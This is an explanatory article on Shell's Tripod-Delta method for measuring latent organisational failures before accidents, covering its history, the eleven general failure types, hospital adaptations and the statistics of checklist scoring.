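# Tripod-Delta: Shell's method for measuring latent failures before accidents

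## Why Shell looked for the causes of accidents before they happened

Tripod is an approach to industrial safety that psychologists at the universities of Leiden and Manchester developed for the oil company Royal Dutch Shell from the late 1980s. It is based on the idea that most accidents begin well before anyone gets hurt, in decisions about equipment, staffing, schedules and procedures. A company can therefore look for the weaknesses these decisions create before they lead to an accident. Tripod-Delta is a checklist of simple questions about daily work, and the answers give a workplace a score on eleven classes of weakness. Tripod Beta, which came later, is for investigating accidents after they happen.

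### The commission from Shell

Willem Wagenaar (1941–2011), a psychologist who had studied decision-making at the Dutch research organisation TNO, became a professor at Leiden in 1982 and began studying the origins of human error. His inaugural lecture was about a ship full of gunpowder that blew up in Leiden in 1807 and killed hundreds of people. The captain had lit a cooking fire on board, but Wagenaar thought it was probably wrong to blame him alone and ignore the other decisions surrounding the ship. He then studied accidents at sea, and this work caught Shell's attention.

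*Safety management systems from Three Mile Island to Piper Alpha* (Swuste, Groeneweg and colleagues, 2017) traces the project to Van Engelshove, a top manager in Shell's Exploration and Production division. He found the number of people killed in the company's operations completely unacceptable and challenged a local manager, Koos Visser, to reduce it. Visser gave research grants to Wagenaar and to James Reason, a psychologist at Manchester. The project, titled "From Jungle to Board Room", was meant to produce a sensible model of how accidents happen, tools for finding their causes, and better safety management techniques. Tripod was named after a three-legged dog in Gabon that was put down for rabies, which it turned out not to have. Jop Groeneweg and Patrick Hudson, both at Leiden, also worked on the project. Groeneweg belonged to Wagenaar's group, so this history is partly a participant's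 own account.

Sources differ on when the research began. In the slides for his talk *The Human Factor*, Hudson (2014) dates it to the beginning of 1987. *Winning hearts and minds*, an article on safety culture, says Shell sponsored the research from 1986 and also names the University of Aberdeen as a partner. The Tripod Foundation's *What is Tripod?* gives only the 1980s and 1990s. Early 1987 is the best date for the research itself because Hudson took part in it, although he was looking back over 27 years. Both dates would fit if Shell promised the money in 1986 and the work began a few months later. The first results came in 1989, when Groeneweg and Wagenaar reported on accident prevention at the Dutch gas producer NAM.

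According to Hudson, major accidents were always the primary concern and personal injuries came second. He says the group wanted to understand the disasters involving the space shuttle Challenger, the Chernobyl reactor, the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise and the oil platform Piper Alpha. The Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988, when the project was already running.

### The trouble with counting accidents

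Most companies judge their safety by the accidents they have had. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, regards accident and injury reporting as the minimum a company must do, but the information usually comes too late and there is too little of it to guide safety decisions.

Suppose a site averages two lost-time accidents a year (injuries bad enough to keep the worker off the job), and they happen independently and at a steady rate. The yearly count then follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of exactly k accidents is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!, where λ is the yearly average. The table compares this site with one whose true average is half as high.

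| Accidents in the year | Average of 2 a year | Average of 1 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 36.8% |
| 1 | 27.1% | 36.8% |
| 2 | 27.1% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 18.0% | 6.1% |
| 4 or more | 14.3% | 1.9% |

The first site has no accidents in 13.5% of years by luck alone. If its managers halve the risk, they will still see two or more accidents, at least the old average, in 26% of years. The count in the first year after the change will be the same as or higher than in the last year before it in 39% of cases, and higher in 18%. Counting for longer helps. Over five years the old rate would give ten accidents on average and the new one five, and the safer site would reach ten in only 3% of such periods. But the plant, the crew and the contractors will probably have changed in that time. Real accidents also tend to cluster, since one storm can cause several, so yearly counts vary even more than the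 table shows.

A second problem is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Companies usually intervene after a bad year. If the first site has four accidents and head office sends in a safety team, there is an 86% chance of fewer than four the next year, even if the team does nothing. Swuste and colleagues report that evaluation studies of that period, which often compared sick leave before and after a measure, were prone to this error. Sick leave records were also biased, and researchers knew little about how much hazard the workers had been exposed to.

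Accident counts are of almost no use for the disasters that Hudson's group had in mind. A platform that would suffer a catastrophe once in fifty years on average has an 82% chance of going any given decade without one.

Reason argues that because chance plays a part in accidents, managers get less reliable feedback about safety than about production. Money spent on production has a fairly certain return, and feedback on it is quick and easy to interpret. Feedback on safety is "largely negative, intermittent, often deceptive", and tends to become compelling only after a major accident or a string of incidents. So when the two goals compete for the same people and hours, production usually takes priority, even if nobody has decided that safety matters less. Managers may also take a bad safety record as proof that operators are careless, particularly if many safety devices are already in place.

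### A hundred accidents at sea

If accident totals are such a poor guide, one could try to learn more from each accident. Wagenaar and Groeneweg did this in their 1987 shipping study. According to Swuste and colleagues, they re-analysed 100 accidents at sea using a checklist that Feggetter had drawn up in 1982 for the human side of aircraft accidents, and sorted the factors into cognitive, social and situational ones. Human error was the main contributing factor in 28% of the cases, and even where technical factors were involved there was always a human element. *Hazard Analysis* (2011), in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia of occupational health, gives a figure of at least 90% for industrial accidents, but that includes every accident to which human error made an important contribution, not just those in which it was the main factor.

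More important for Tripod, Wagenaar and Groeneweg found that the errors had not been recognisable as errors before the accident. A ship's officer who skips a check sees only a small omission, not the other circumstances, some created by people he has never met, that will turn it into a collision. The researchers called such events "impossible accidents" because the combination of causes was so intricate that those involved could not have worked out where their own actions were leading.

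Campaigns for more care or awareness assume that people can see the danger and choose to ignore it. If people cannot see it, much ordinary safety work is misdirected. Wagenaar and Groeneweg expected little from such campaigns. In 1987 they still proposed remedies for the behaviour of the people on board, including wrong habits, wrong diagnoses and lack of attention, but these had to work even if nobody understood the link between the behaviour and a later accident. The research that followed looked for the causes of such behaviour. An accident can unfold in endless ways, but far fewer conditions lead people into mistakes, and the Leiden group traced these conditions to poor management decisions. According to Swuste and colleagues, analyses of accidents at NAM and of cases in which the Dutch police had misused force repeatedly supported this.

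All 100 cases in the shipping study ended in an accident. Without uneventful voyages to compare them with, we cannot tell whether the same muddles and omissions were any rarer on ships that came home safely. The study is good evidence that the people on board could not see the accident coming, but much weaker evidence that a particular weakness raises the risk. A checklist meant to work before an accident depends on that link between weakness and risk.

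### From management decision to accident

Tripod's causal model, as Reason describes it, is a chain that begins far from the work itself, with senior managers. They divide money, equipment, people and time between production and safety. Some of their decisions will be mistaken even in the best-run organisations, and Reason thinks it more useful to detect and repair the consequences than to hope for managers who never err.

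A latent failure is a weakness created by a mistaken decision made away from the work itself, and it can go unnoticed until it contributes to an accident. (James Reason later preferred the term "latent condition".) Examples include too few people on a shift, an unusable procedure and shoddy maintenance. Managers, designers and regulators can all create latent failures.

Latent failures produce preconditions, which are states of mind or of the workplace that make an unsafe act likely, such as haste, ignorance of how the system works, or a confusing display. An unsafe act, which Reason also calls an active failure, is an error or rule violation with immediate effect by someone doing the work. Most unsafe acts do no harm because of barriers, or defences, which are measures meant to protect against a hazard, such as an automatic shutdown, a guard rail or a second person who checks. An accident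 happens when the barriers that should have stopped the sequence fail or are missing. This usually takes several causes at once, often with an unusual local circumstance as the trigger.

The Herald of Free Enterprise disaster shows the whole chain. The ferry left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized. In Reason's account, the crew was overworked and too small, and management was pressing hard for a tight schedule. Hudson's diagram of the event also includes the lack of a checking system, the lack of any indication that the doors were open, and a departure already five minutes late. The chain starts with the decisions about crew and schedule. The missing checking system and indicator are latent failures, which also left the ship without the barriers it needed. Fatigue and haste are the preconditions. The unsafe acts were that the assistant bosun was asleep,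 the chief officer left the car deck, and the master assumed that the ship was ready. The local circumstance was that an unusually high tide and an unsuitable berth had left the ferry trimmed nose-down. An inquiry that stopped at the assistant bosun would have found a true cause but left the next ferry with the same schedule and no indicator.

The ILO Encyclopaedia argues against trying to break the chain at the precondition, for example by making sure that nobody works in haste, because managers cannot effectively control what goes on in people's heads. It says they should treat such states of mind as a black box and change the working environment that produces them. The same article rates six ways of influencing behaviour. It rates foolproof design and appeals to motivation as poor; instruction, reward and punishment, and selection as medium; and only changing the environment as good, although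 the cost is high. These ratings are judgements that draw on Wagenaar's own writing, not trial results.

Reason cites an analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a body of companies that run nuclear plants, which found 387 root causes in 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984. Human performance problems made up 52% of the causes and design deficiencies 33%. Reason calculates that control room operators initiated only about 8% of all root causes. That figure corresponds to a single subcategory, failure to follow procedures, which was 16% of the human performance problems. Lack of knowledge or training accounted for another 18% of those problems, and attributing these to the operators as well would raise their share to about 18% of all root causes. The exact share depends on how one sorts the causes, but under either count most of them did not start with the operators.

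The three feet of the tripod represent the underlying causes, unsafe acts and incident in this chain. Hudson's diagram of the model also shows hazards, triggers and defences. Investigators have always been able to identify the unsafe acts and the incident, but the underlying causes, or latent failures, had been missing from their investigations. *Accident Investigation Using the Tripod Method* (1994), a paper on Shell's practice, counts unsafe acts, failed defences and accidents as the more tangible components of an investigation. It also describes a tendency in all organisations to blame accidents on the stupidity or carelessness of the people who suffer them.

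### Types and tokens

The argument for working on latent failures rests on the philosophical distinction between a type and its tokens, which Reason credits Hudson with first applying to accidents. The word "the" is one type, and each printed "the" on a page is a token of it. In Tripod, deficient training is a type. Its tokens are the conditions it creates in particular people, for example one worker who misjudges a hazard and another who falls behind and has to rush. Rushing is in turn a type, with an almost unlimited number of unsafe acts as its tokens.

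Suppose a fitter in a hurry leaves out a bolt. The company can discipline the fitter and write a rule about that bolt, but the rule will not help when somebody else in a hurry misreads a gauge. Reason calls this approach "tokenism" and considers it futile because most unsafe acts are unforeseeable and some are quite bizarre. If the hurry comes from bad planning, better planning removes the reason for both mistakes and for many others that nobody has thought of. The Tripod researchers therefore sorted latent failures into a small number of general failure types, eleven in the finished method, such as design, procedures and maintenance management.

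Reason says that repairing a type could "in principle" eliminate a large class of tokens, but he allows that a few familiar acts, such as working without protective equipment, do respond to programmes aimed directly at them. Some unsafe acts will occur whatever the company does, so it still needs its barriers. Reason also describes a difficulty, though he doesn't press it. Each latent failure can contribute to several preconditions, and each precondition can have several latent failures behind it. Poor training can lead to time pressure, but so can poor scheduling, inadequate procedures and bad maintenance, so a company that repairs only its training may find its people as rushed as before. One repair can prevent many different unsafe acts, but how many depends on what else is wrong, which is a reason to examine all the types together and begin with the worst.

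Reason also acknowledged in 1990 that his idea of resident pathogens, a medical metaphor for latent failures, was far from a workable theory. He compared it with accident proneness, the discredited belief that some people are born to have accidents. That belief collapsed when researchers found that the people who had many accidents were not consistently the same ones, and when they failed to find an accident-prone personality. Reason warned that the idea of latent failures would also be discredited if investigators could identify them only in hindsight, accident by accident. For the idea to be useful, someone would have to establish a general set of indicators of an organisation's health, then show a clear connection between those indicators and accidents across many kinds of system.

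## The eleven general failure types

The Tripod researchers proposed the eleven general failure types as the set of indicators that Reason had called for. The table explains each type, based on the definitions in the ILO Encyclopaedia. The examples from oil and gas work are hypothetical.

| Type | What is wrong | Example from oil and gas work |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Tools and equipment are missing or in poor condition. | The only good torque wrench is on another platform, so a crew tightens flange bolts by feel. |
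| Design | The layout of a plant, or the form of a single piece of equipment, makes it easy to use wrongly. | Two identical valve handles sit side by side, and one of them vents gas. |
| Maintenance management | The company plans, describes or records its maintenance badly. | A pump is out of service for repair, but the night shift has no list of open jobs and starts it. |
| Procedures | Operating instructions are unclear, outdated, impractical or hard to find. | The start-up manual for a compressor describes a control panel that the company replaced two years ago. |
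| Error-enforcing conditions | Surroundings or working hours make mistakes more likely. | A crew has worked for 24 hours without a break to finish a well test. |
| Housekeeping | People have known about a problem for a long time and left it alone. | Scrap pipe has blocked half of an escape route for months, and everyone walks round it. |
| Incompatible goals | Safety loses out to time pressure, a tight budget or some other aim. | A supervisor postpones a test of the blowout preventer, the valve assembly that seals a well in an emergency, because the rig is expensive to hire. |
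| Communication | Information between departments or people arrives late, goes astray or never existed. | Engineers onshore lower a pressure limit, and the operators offshore hear of it a month later. |
| Organisation | The company or project has an unclear structure or poor management. | The operator and the drilling contractor each believe that the other inspects the cranes. |
| Training | People lack the training or experience that their work requires. | A technician who has never worked near hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas, joins a crew on a well that produces it. |
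| Defences | Protection against a hazard is poor or missing, so a disturbance can become an accident. | A pump room has no gas detector, and a small leak builds up until something ignites it. |

### Types that need more explanation

The ILO Encyclopaedia defines housekeeping failures only as failures due to poor housekeeping. Although the word ordinarily means tidiness, in Tripod the important thing is that the problem is old and familiar. An oil leak on a walkway isn't a housekeeping failure if the crew cleans it up that afternoon, but if the oil is still there months later, the company also has a housekeeping failure, because people have had time to deal with it and nobody has. *Patient safety* (Van Beuzekom, Boer and colleagues, 2012), a review of latent failures in hospitals that Hudson co-wrote, points out that a clean and tidy room can still fail on housekeeping if nobody can find anything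 in it. It calls housekeeping a critical test of the organisation. Managers may know about such a problem and do nothing, or they may not know about it, and either is a bad sign.

Incompatible goals can affect one person, a work group or a whole company. A mechanic who wants to catch the last helicopter home has a private reason to skip a final check. In a crew that looks down on anyone who stops a job over a small doubt, wanting to fit in conflicts with being careful. At company level, managers may set a production target that leaves no time for the shutdown that their own safety rules require. *The ecometric properties of a measurement instrument for prospective risk analysis* (van Schoten, Baines and colleagues, 2014) tests a hospital version of Tripod and includes Groeneweg among its authors. Its definition covers a similar range of goals (production, financial, political, social and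 individual), any of which may pull people away from the best way of working.

Two safety goals can also conflict. In the hospital review, van Beuzekom and colleagues describe an urgent operation that leaves too little time for the checks that should precede it. They regard incompatible goals as one of the most fundamental types, since one can see all behaviour as an adaptation to conflicting demands. But a type this broad is hard to distinguish from the others. For example, a company that saves money by not buying a second torque wrench has both a hardware failure and a goal conflict.

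Error-enforcing conditions overlap with preconditions, since a precondition can also be a feature of the workplace. The best way to separate them is to ask what a manager decided. If a manager draws up a roster that keeps a crew at work for 24 hours, the roster is the latent failure and the crew's exhaustion is the precondition. Managers also decide whether to lift cargo in a high wind, even though they cannot change the weather in the North Sea.

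Defences act later in the causal chain than the other ten types. Poor training or a bad manual makes errors more likely. A missing gas detector doesn't cause errors, but it removes a chance to stop the consequences. The ILO Encyclopaedia article gives the example of a car that slides off the road, killing a driver who isn't wearing a seat belt. The slide is an operational disturbance, and the death makes it an accident. The article does not regard defences as a true general failure type because the other ten concern preventing disturbances, while defences concern what happens after one.

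The same article warns managers against relying on last-line barriers, on the grounds that these are largely outside their control. That is hard to accept for an oil platform, where managers choose, buy and test the detectors and shutdown valves. A better reason to score defences separately is that a company can have excellent barriers and still produce many errors that they have to stop, which a single combined score would hide.

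### Where the list came from

The researchers compiled the list from accident records, site visits and their own judgement. The records alone would not have been enough, because they rarely went as far back as latent failures. According to van Beuzekom and colleagues, analyses of major disasters and of accidents at sea, in oil and gas production, on railways and in aviation have all shown that the contributing causes fit into a limited number of classes. They say the classes must cover every kind of potential cause and help people see where in the organisation they can make repairs.

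The number of types has to come mainly from how useful the list is for repairs. A type is useful if a poor score on it leads to a particular manager or department that can fix the problem. Coverage does little to determine the number, because the type "organisation" covers how people manage a project and run a company, and with a class that broad even a list of three or four types could cover everything.

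The list has eleven types for practical reasons, and accident theory does not require that number. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, maintenance management is not strictly a separate type, because it combines factors that already appear under other headings. It is included because maintenance plays a part in so many accidents and most organisations have a separate department for it. A company with a different structure might reasonably want a different list. If the list were limited to strictly causal types, it would have nine, without maintenance management and defences. Wagenaar used ten types in the profiles of two production platforms that he published in 1992, leaving out defences.

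It would be a better choice if different people usually put the same weakness under the same heading. The evidence on this is mixed. The ILO article claims, citing a 1994 master's thesis from Leiden, that analysts can identify and classify causes very reliably if they combine about ten similar accidents. Its example of four similar accidents shows why one is not enough: housekeeping was a major problem in the first accident but only a minor one over all four, while design, procedures and incompatible goals scored high every time. Combining accidents helps with chance differences between them, but it doesn't help if the headings overlap.

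The eleven types overlap in places. The article defines procedures and maintenance management in almost the same words, except that one covers operating procedures and the other maintenance procedures. Its 20 sample questions on communication include one about procedures that are hard to read, one about procedures with conflicting information, and one about breakdowns of the telephone system, which could equally count as hardware. The missing door indicator on the Herald of Free Enterprise was both a design fault and a missing defence. This overlap is harmless if the company only wants to find things to repair, but it matters more if managers compare the scores and conclude that their problem is communication rather than procedures. Van Schoten and colleagues found that scores on the five types in their hospital version tended to rise and fall together.

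The Human Factors Analysis Methodology, a checking tool that a US-based multinational chemical company was developing in the early 1990s, rests on a very similar view of error but has a longer list than Tripod's eleven types. It is described as having 20 groups of factors, although the published list has 21 entries: seven for management, ten for operations in general and four for particular kinds of work, such as work at control panels. It separates levels that Tripod combines. For example, training is listed under operations, while the effectiveness of the training system is listed under management. If assessors find that a plant's procedures are poor, they also examine how the company develops procedures, because other sites may have the same problem.

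A Tripod survey covers all eleven types every time, and only the questions vary with the kind of work. Users of the chemical company's method first screen a plant for the areas most vulnerable to human error, then apply the factors relevant there. They would rarely need the whole list, so the list can be longer without making the questionnaire longer. With 20 questions for each type, the number in the ILO article, Tripod's eleven types already require 220 answers, and 20 types would require 400. But areas that look healthy in the screening get no closer look, and two plants assessed on different factors are hard to compare.

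The longer list also includes stress and individual factors. Tripod's developers classed these as preconditions and left them out because they doubted that managers could control them directly.

### Five general types and six specific ones

Groeneweg later divided the eleven types into five that apply to any organisation and six that are specific to the oil industry. *Effectiveness of classroom based crew resource management training* (Kemper, de Bruijne and colleagues, 2011), the plan for a trial of teamwork training in six Dutch intensive care units, includes this division. The five general types are training, communication, organisation, procedures and incompatible goals. That leaves hardware, design, maintenance management, error-enforcing conditions, housekeeping and defences as the specific ones. By this time the types were called "basic risk factors", a name Dutch users had adopted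 because the abbreviation GFT was already associated with waste disposal in the Netherlands.

The division makes much more sense for the questions than for the types themselves. A hospital has equipment that breaks, displays that are hard to read and alarms that should warn the staff, just as an oil platform does. But the concrete signs of trouble differ, so a question about drilling tools would not work in a hospital, while one about a cancelled meeting makes sense in a ward, an office or a refinery. The sample list on communication in the ILO Encyclopaedia contains only questions that apply in at least 80% of industries, and it would be difficult to write such a list for hardware. "Specific" is best taken to mean that somebody has to write new questions for each industry. A company that drops the six specific types when it borrows the method avoids this work but also stops examining its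 equipment.

Published accounts disagree about the size of the full questionnaire. Kemper and colleagues, citing Groeneweg, give eleven types and say the five general ones have 75 questions in total, or 15 each. Van Schoten and colleagues also give 75 questions for the five general types, but they describe a full version with "ten further specific risk factors" and 150 questions in total. That would make fifteen types, with an average of 7.5 questions for each specific one. The ILO article gives eleven types with 20 questions each.

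There are very probably eleven types. Kemper and colleagues attribute that number to Groeneweg, and the ILO article names and defines all eleven, whereas van Schoten and colleagues do not name their "ten further" types. Their total of 150 questions would make sense if the full version had ten types altogether, like Wagenaar's profiles from 1992, with 15 questions for each. "Ten further" would then be a slip for "ten". Some doubt remains, because this explanation rests on arithmetic alone and Groeneweg co-authored the paper that says "ten further". The number of questions per type may differ between versions, so 15 and 20 could both be correct.

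### The list in the operating theatre

Hospitals are the best example of how the list changes outside the oil industry. A group at Leiden that included Hudson developed a questionnaire for operating theatres and intensive care units, the Leiden Operating Theatre and Intensive Care Safety scale. *Patient safety in the operating room* (van Beuzekom, Boer and colleagues, 2012) describes the scale as having 51 questions on eleven latent risk factors, the paper's term for the general failure types. Tripod also has eleven, but they are not the same ones. The group's hospital review has a slightly different list of ten. The table places factors with similar meanings side by side.

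| Tripod | Operating-theatre scale (questions) | Hospital review |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Material resources (5) | Equipment, design and maintenance |
| Design | Design (4) | Equipment, design and maintenance |
| Maintenance management | Maintenance (4) | Equipment, design and maintenance |
| Procedures | Quality of procedures (6) | Procedures |
| Training | Training (6) | Training |
| Communication | Communication (6) | Communication |
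| Organisation | Planning and coordination (3) | Planning and organisation |
| Incompatible goals | None | Incompatible goals |
| Housekeeping | None | Housekeeping |
| Error-enforcing conditions | None | None |
| Defences | None | None |
| None | Staffing resources (6) | Staffing |
| None | Teamwork (4) | Teamwork and team training |
| None | Team instruction (3) | Teamwork and team training |
| None | Situational awareness (4) | Situational awareness |

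Seven of Tripod's types remain in the scale in some form. They include hardware, design and maintenance management, which are supposedly specific to oil, but not incompatible goals, which is supposedly common to all organisations. This fits poorly with the division into general and specific types, and better with the view that the questions, rather than the types, are specific to an industry.

The additions reflect work in an operating theatre, where surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses depend on one another from minute to minute. Teamwork and the instructions that team members receive became separate factors. The review retains housekeeping, but in this setting the term mainly means hygiene.

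The Leiden group arrived at its factors partly by logical analysis of the original Tripod structure and partly by factor analysis, a statistical technique that groups questions people tend to answer in a similar way. These methods can lead to different lists, as with situational awareness, a team's grasp of what is going on and what will happen next. According to the review, it can be seen as a result rather than a factor, and in Tripod's chain it would be a precondition. The group kept it because it reliably appeared as a separate factor in the data and because people can train for it. But answers that go together show only that people see the matters in question as related, not that a manager can repair them separately or that they lie at the start of the causal chain. One of the sample questions on situational awareness is about the exchange of information during surgery, which in Tripod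 would belong under communication.

A factor can also drop out of such an analysis when the answers to its questions do not correlate with one another, even if the weakness is real. Incompatible goals might easily drop out for this reason, because a nurse's conflict between speed and checking has little in common with an administrator's conflict between staff and budget. The scale has no heading for incompatible goals, although its developers consider them fundamental.

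### What a fixed list can miss

People who work from a list mostly find what is on it. If a weakness has no heading, nobody writes a question about it or scores it, and managers may assume there is no problem. For example, none of Tripod's eleven types is called staffing, although too small a crew was one of the latent failures behind the Herald of Free Enterprise disaster. In their hospital review, van Beuzekom and colleagues call understaffing one of the greatest threats to patient safety.

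According to the hospital review, the developers designed the original types to be wide enough to cover all the areas that might create problems, not only the technical or human ones. A staff shortage, for example, can go under organisation, or under incompatible goals if the company is saving on wages. The review also describes its own list as a rearrangement of the original set to suit hospitals, so the group did not regard the headings as fixed for every industry.

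This answer works for an investigator who already knows that a crew was too small and needs somewhere to record it. It works less well before an accident, when a weakness comes to light only if the questionnaire contains a question about it. A survey could have 20 good questions on organisation and none on crew size. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes a partial safeguard. Each checklist is drawn from a database of a few hundred questions, and the selection must cover every aspect of a type, so a set on hardware includes questions about both absent and defective equipment. This safeguard is limited to the aspects that somebody has thought of.

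Another safeguard is to ask people who know the work. When van Schoten and colleagues adapted the questionnaire for hospitals, they asked 14 nurses and researchers to judge each question and say whether anything important was missing. The nurses mostly suggested ways to make the questions fit hospital work better, and the researchers commented on structure and answer categories. The finished version kept the same five types. This may be because the five were sufficient, or because the experts were reviewing a questionnaire that already had those headings, and a missing subject is harder to notice than a flaw in a question. The operating-theatre scale suggests that the starting point mattered, because the Leiden group was free to change the headings and included staffing, teamwork and situational awareness.

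Without a list, people tend to look at the causes they know best, and an engineer may never think to ask about cancelled meetings. The Energy Institute's *Useful tools and resources*, a page of guidance for Tripod users, recommends eleven tables of common preconditions and underlying causes, both to suggest lines of inquiry and to classify causes consistently. Consistent classes let a company add up the causes of many incidents. If every investigator invented new headings, the company could not count how many accidents poor procedures had caused.

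The most practical remedy is to keep the list and add an open question. In the operating-theatre study, van Beuzekom and colleagues also asked staff to describe in their own words the conditions that affected patient safety in their department. On average, staff raised three times as many issues about factors with poor scores as about factors with good ones, so the two ways of asking broadly agreed. But the comparison covers only issues that fitted the scale's factors, so it doesn't show how many others there were. Testing a list properly would mean counting the answers that fit none of its headings and adding a type when enough of them concern the same thing.

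## How checklist answers become a failure state profile

Tripod-Delta measures the general failure types indirectly. To score procedures, for example, the crew answers questions about small, concrete events that happen more often when procedures are bad, rather than grading the procedures directly. The share of adverse answers is the score. A bar chart of the scores for all the types is the workplace's failure state profile.

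### From a weakness to a question

The first step is to ask people who know the work. *The contribution of human factors to accidents in the offshore oil industry* (Gordon, 1998) describes how Hudson and his colleagues did this in a desert drilling operation. Specialists on a rig, such as the tool pusher (who runs the drilling crew) and the drilling supervisor (who represents the oil company), rated their rig on each general failure type. The researchers developed a checklist from these ratings and sent it to six rigs.

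A manager learns very little from a rating such as "training is poor", and nobody can check it. To turn it into an indicator question, somebody has to think of a sign of poor training that a worker could have seen. The first two questions in the table follow real Tripod questions, and the other two are invented.

| Type | Indicator question | Adverse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Error-enforcing conditions | Has anyone here worked for 24 hours without a break? | Yes |
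| Procedures | In the past four weeks, have you had to work with procedures that contain conflicting information? | Yes |
| Hardware | In the past four weeks, have you had to wait for a tool because another crew was using it? | Yes |
| Training | Did the newest member of your crew spend the first shift with an experienced colleague? | No |

The last question is about good practice, so its adverse answer is "no". In their operating-theatre scale, van Beuzekom and colleagues also treat both the absence of good practice and the presence of a problem as signs of a latent failure. They compare the approach to a health check, in which a doctor measures a few vital signs. A single bad sign proves little, because a crew may have worked for 24 hours when a storm kept the relief crew ashore, and the roster may still be sensible. If many signs of the same type are bad, coincidence becomes a less likely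 explanation.

The questions are about facts because opinions depend on what people are used to. A crew that has always worked very long shifts may honestly say that its hours are acceptable, but it will still answer "yes" to the question about 24 hours. An auditor can compare that answer with the roster. *Towards a new tool for measuring Safety Management Systems performance* (Cambon, Guarnieri and Groeneweg, 2006) describes the survey as a way to collect "factual verifiable operational experiences" anonymously. It says participants should be able to link each question directly to something they know, have seen or do themselves.

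A Tripod checklist differs from an audit of documents. An auditor of a safety management system may ask whether the company has a training procedure and keeps it up to date. A company can do both and still send out a crew without enough qualified people, so in Tripod the crew answers questions about its own experience.

The questions don't have to mention safety either. In *Assessing the statistical properties and underlying model structure of fifteen safety constructs*, Van Kampen, van der Beek and colleagues (2017) point out that most safety surveys cover only the communication of safety information, although communication in general can contribute to accidents. A question about a cancelled planning meeting covers this more general communication, and respondents can less easily tell which answer makes the site look safe.

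Some questions in the database are less factual than they should be. Cambon and colleagues quote one example, "Are the management's statements in line with their actions?" Two people who heard the same speech and saw the same budget could answer it differently. A more factual question would be whether, in the past four weeks, a manager had told the respondent to carry on with a job after someone reported a safety problem.

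The time limit in a question also affects the score. Suppose a crew runs into conflicting procedures at random, once every three months on average. The chance of this happening at least once is 26% in four weeks and 86% in six months. People remember the past four weeks better, but a four-week question will often miss a rare problem. Scores from questions with different time limits are therefore not comparable, even if the wording is otherwise the same.

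### The database and the checklist

Cambon and colleagues put the central database, called the Delta Base, at around 1,500 validated questions. The ILO Encyclopaedia gives a few hundred, possibly because its article describes an earlier stage of the database. The size limits how many surveys can be run without repeating questions. If 1,500 questions are spread evenly over eleven types, there are about 136 for each, enough for six checklists of 20 questions per type. A database of 330 has only 30 per type, so the second checklist would have to reuse at least ten of the first 20. In practice fewer questions are usable, because they have to suit the activity and the country.

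Writing good questions takes several rounds, as Van Kampen and colleagues, including Groeneweg, found with a later, broader questionnaire on safety and daily operations. One researcher drafted questions, another refined them, and five colleagues reviewed two versions for clarity. This produced about 300 questions on 38 subjects. After using them in eight projects, the team replaced abstract language with words that people on the shop floor would understand and removed questions that asked two things at once.

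The results also depend on who fills in the checklist. In the desert project, training came out as the main problem, and defences and hardware as the least important. But Gordon reports that after training, the tool pushers ranked incompatible goals and error-enforcing conditions highest, while the drilling supervisors ranked organisation and operating procedures highest. Rig staff thought communication was good, but office staff thought it was poor.

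These disagreements could be differences of opinion, which factual questions would reduce, or differences of experience. An engineer in the office who waits two days for a report from the rig has a communication problem that the rig crew never notices. Pooling the answers can hide such a problem. If 40 people on the rig give adverse answers to 20% of the communication questions and five people in the office to 60%, the pooled score is only 24%. A separate profile for each group would show that the trouble is at the office end, but in a group of five, colleagues might recognise each other's answers.

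### A worked example

The score for each type is the number of adverse answers divided by the number of questions. In this invented example, a maintenance crew on a gas platform agrees on its answers to 20 questions on each of three types.

| Type | Adverse answers out of 20 | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 9 | 45% | 11 points |
| Training | 6 | 30% | 10 points |
| Hardware | 2 | 10% | 7 points |

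Procedures have the longest bar, but they may not be the best place for the manager to begin. The crew answered only 20 of the database's questions on each type, and another 20 would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies from one set of questions to another. If the questions are a random draw from a large database, it is √(p × (1 − p) / n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For training, that is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20), or about 0.10.

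The gap between procedures and training is 15 points, and its standard error is also about 15 points (the square root of the sum of the two squared errors). Statisticians usually want a gap to be about twice its standard error before they call it real. If the crew were equally weak on both types, chance would still produce a gap this large about 40% of the time, so the manager can't tell which of the two is worse. The gap between procedures and hardware is 35 points, or 2.7 times its standard error, so the manager can be fairly confident that this difference is real.

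Reliably separating 30% from 45% would take about 80 questions on each type, or nearly 900 for all eleven. Asking more people is easier, but the benefit is limited. If 30 people answer the same 20 questions about facts they all know, their answers will be nearly the same as one person's. Extra respondents correct for lapses of memory and differences between shifts, but not for chance in which questions the checklist contains.

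The formula somewhat overstates the error when the questions are selected to cover every aspect of a type, as the ILO Encyclopaedia says they must be, because this usually gives a steadier result than a purely random draw. It also overstates the error when the checklist contains a large part of the database. With 20 questions from a database of only 30, the standard error for training would be 6 points. But that is the error in estimating the score on those 30 questions, and a small database may itself be a poor sample of the possible signs.

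Managers naturally look at the longest of a profile's eleven bars, which creates a further problem. Suppose a workplace has a true score of 30% on all eleven types. With 20 random questions per type, there is a 73% chance that at least one bar will reach 45% or more, and a 71% chance that at least one will be 15% or less. Such a profile would seem to show a clear strength and a clear weakness that do not exist. The longest bar will also tend to shrink in the next survey if the questions are new, even if nobody repairs anything, because of regression to the mean.

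### Two production platforms

Wagenaar's 1992 chart shows the profiles of two production platforms, A and B, on a scale of five grades from "very good" to "very poor". The manager of each platform was meant to direct corrective work at the failure types with poor grades. Choosing the remedy is a separate step.

Two profiles on one chart can also help locate a cause. If both platforms do badly on procedures, the cause may well be in the office that writes procedures for both. If only Platform A does badly, the manager should look there first. This works best if both crews answered the same questions, since otherwise one crew may have had a harder set.

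Grades such as "average" need a standard of comparison. A raw score of 45% on procedures and 30% on training may mean only that the questions on procedures were stricter. For example, most crews have had to wait for a tool, but very few have had one break and injure somebody. A checklist full of questions about problems as common as waiting for a tool would make hardware look bad at every site. A company can correct for this by comparing each score with the usual score on the same questions at similar sites.

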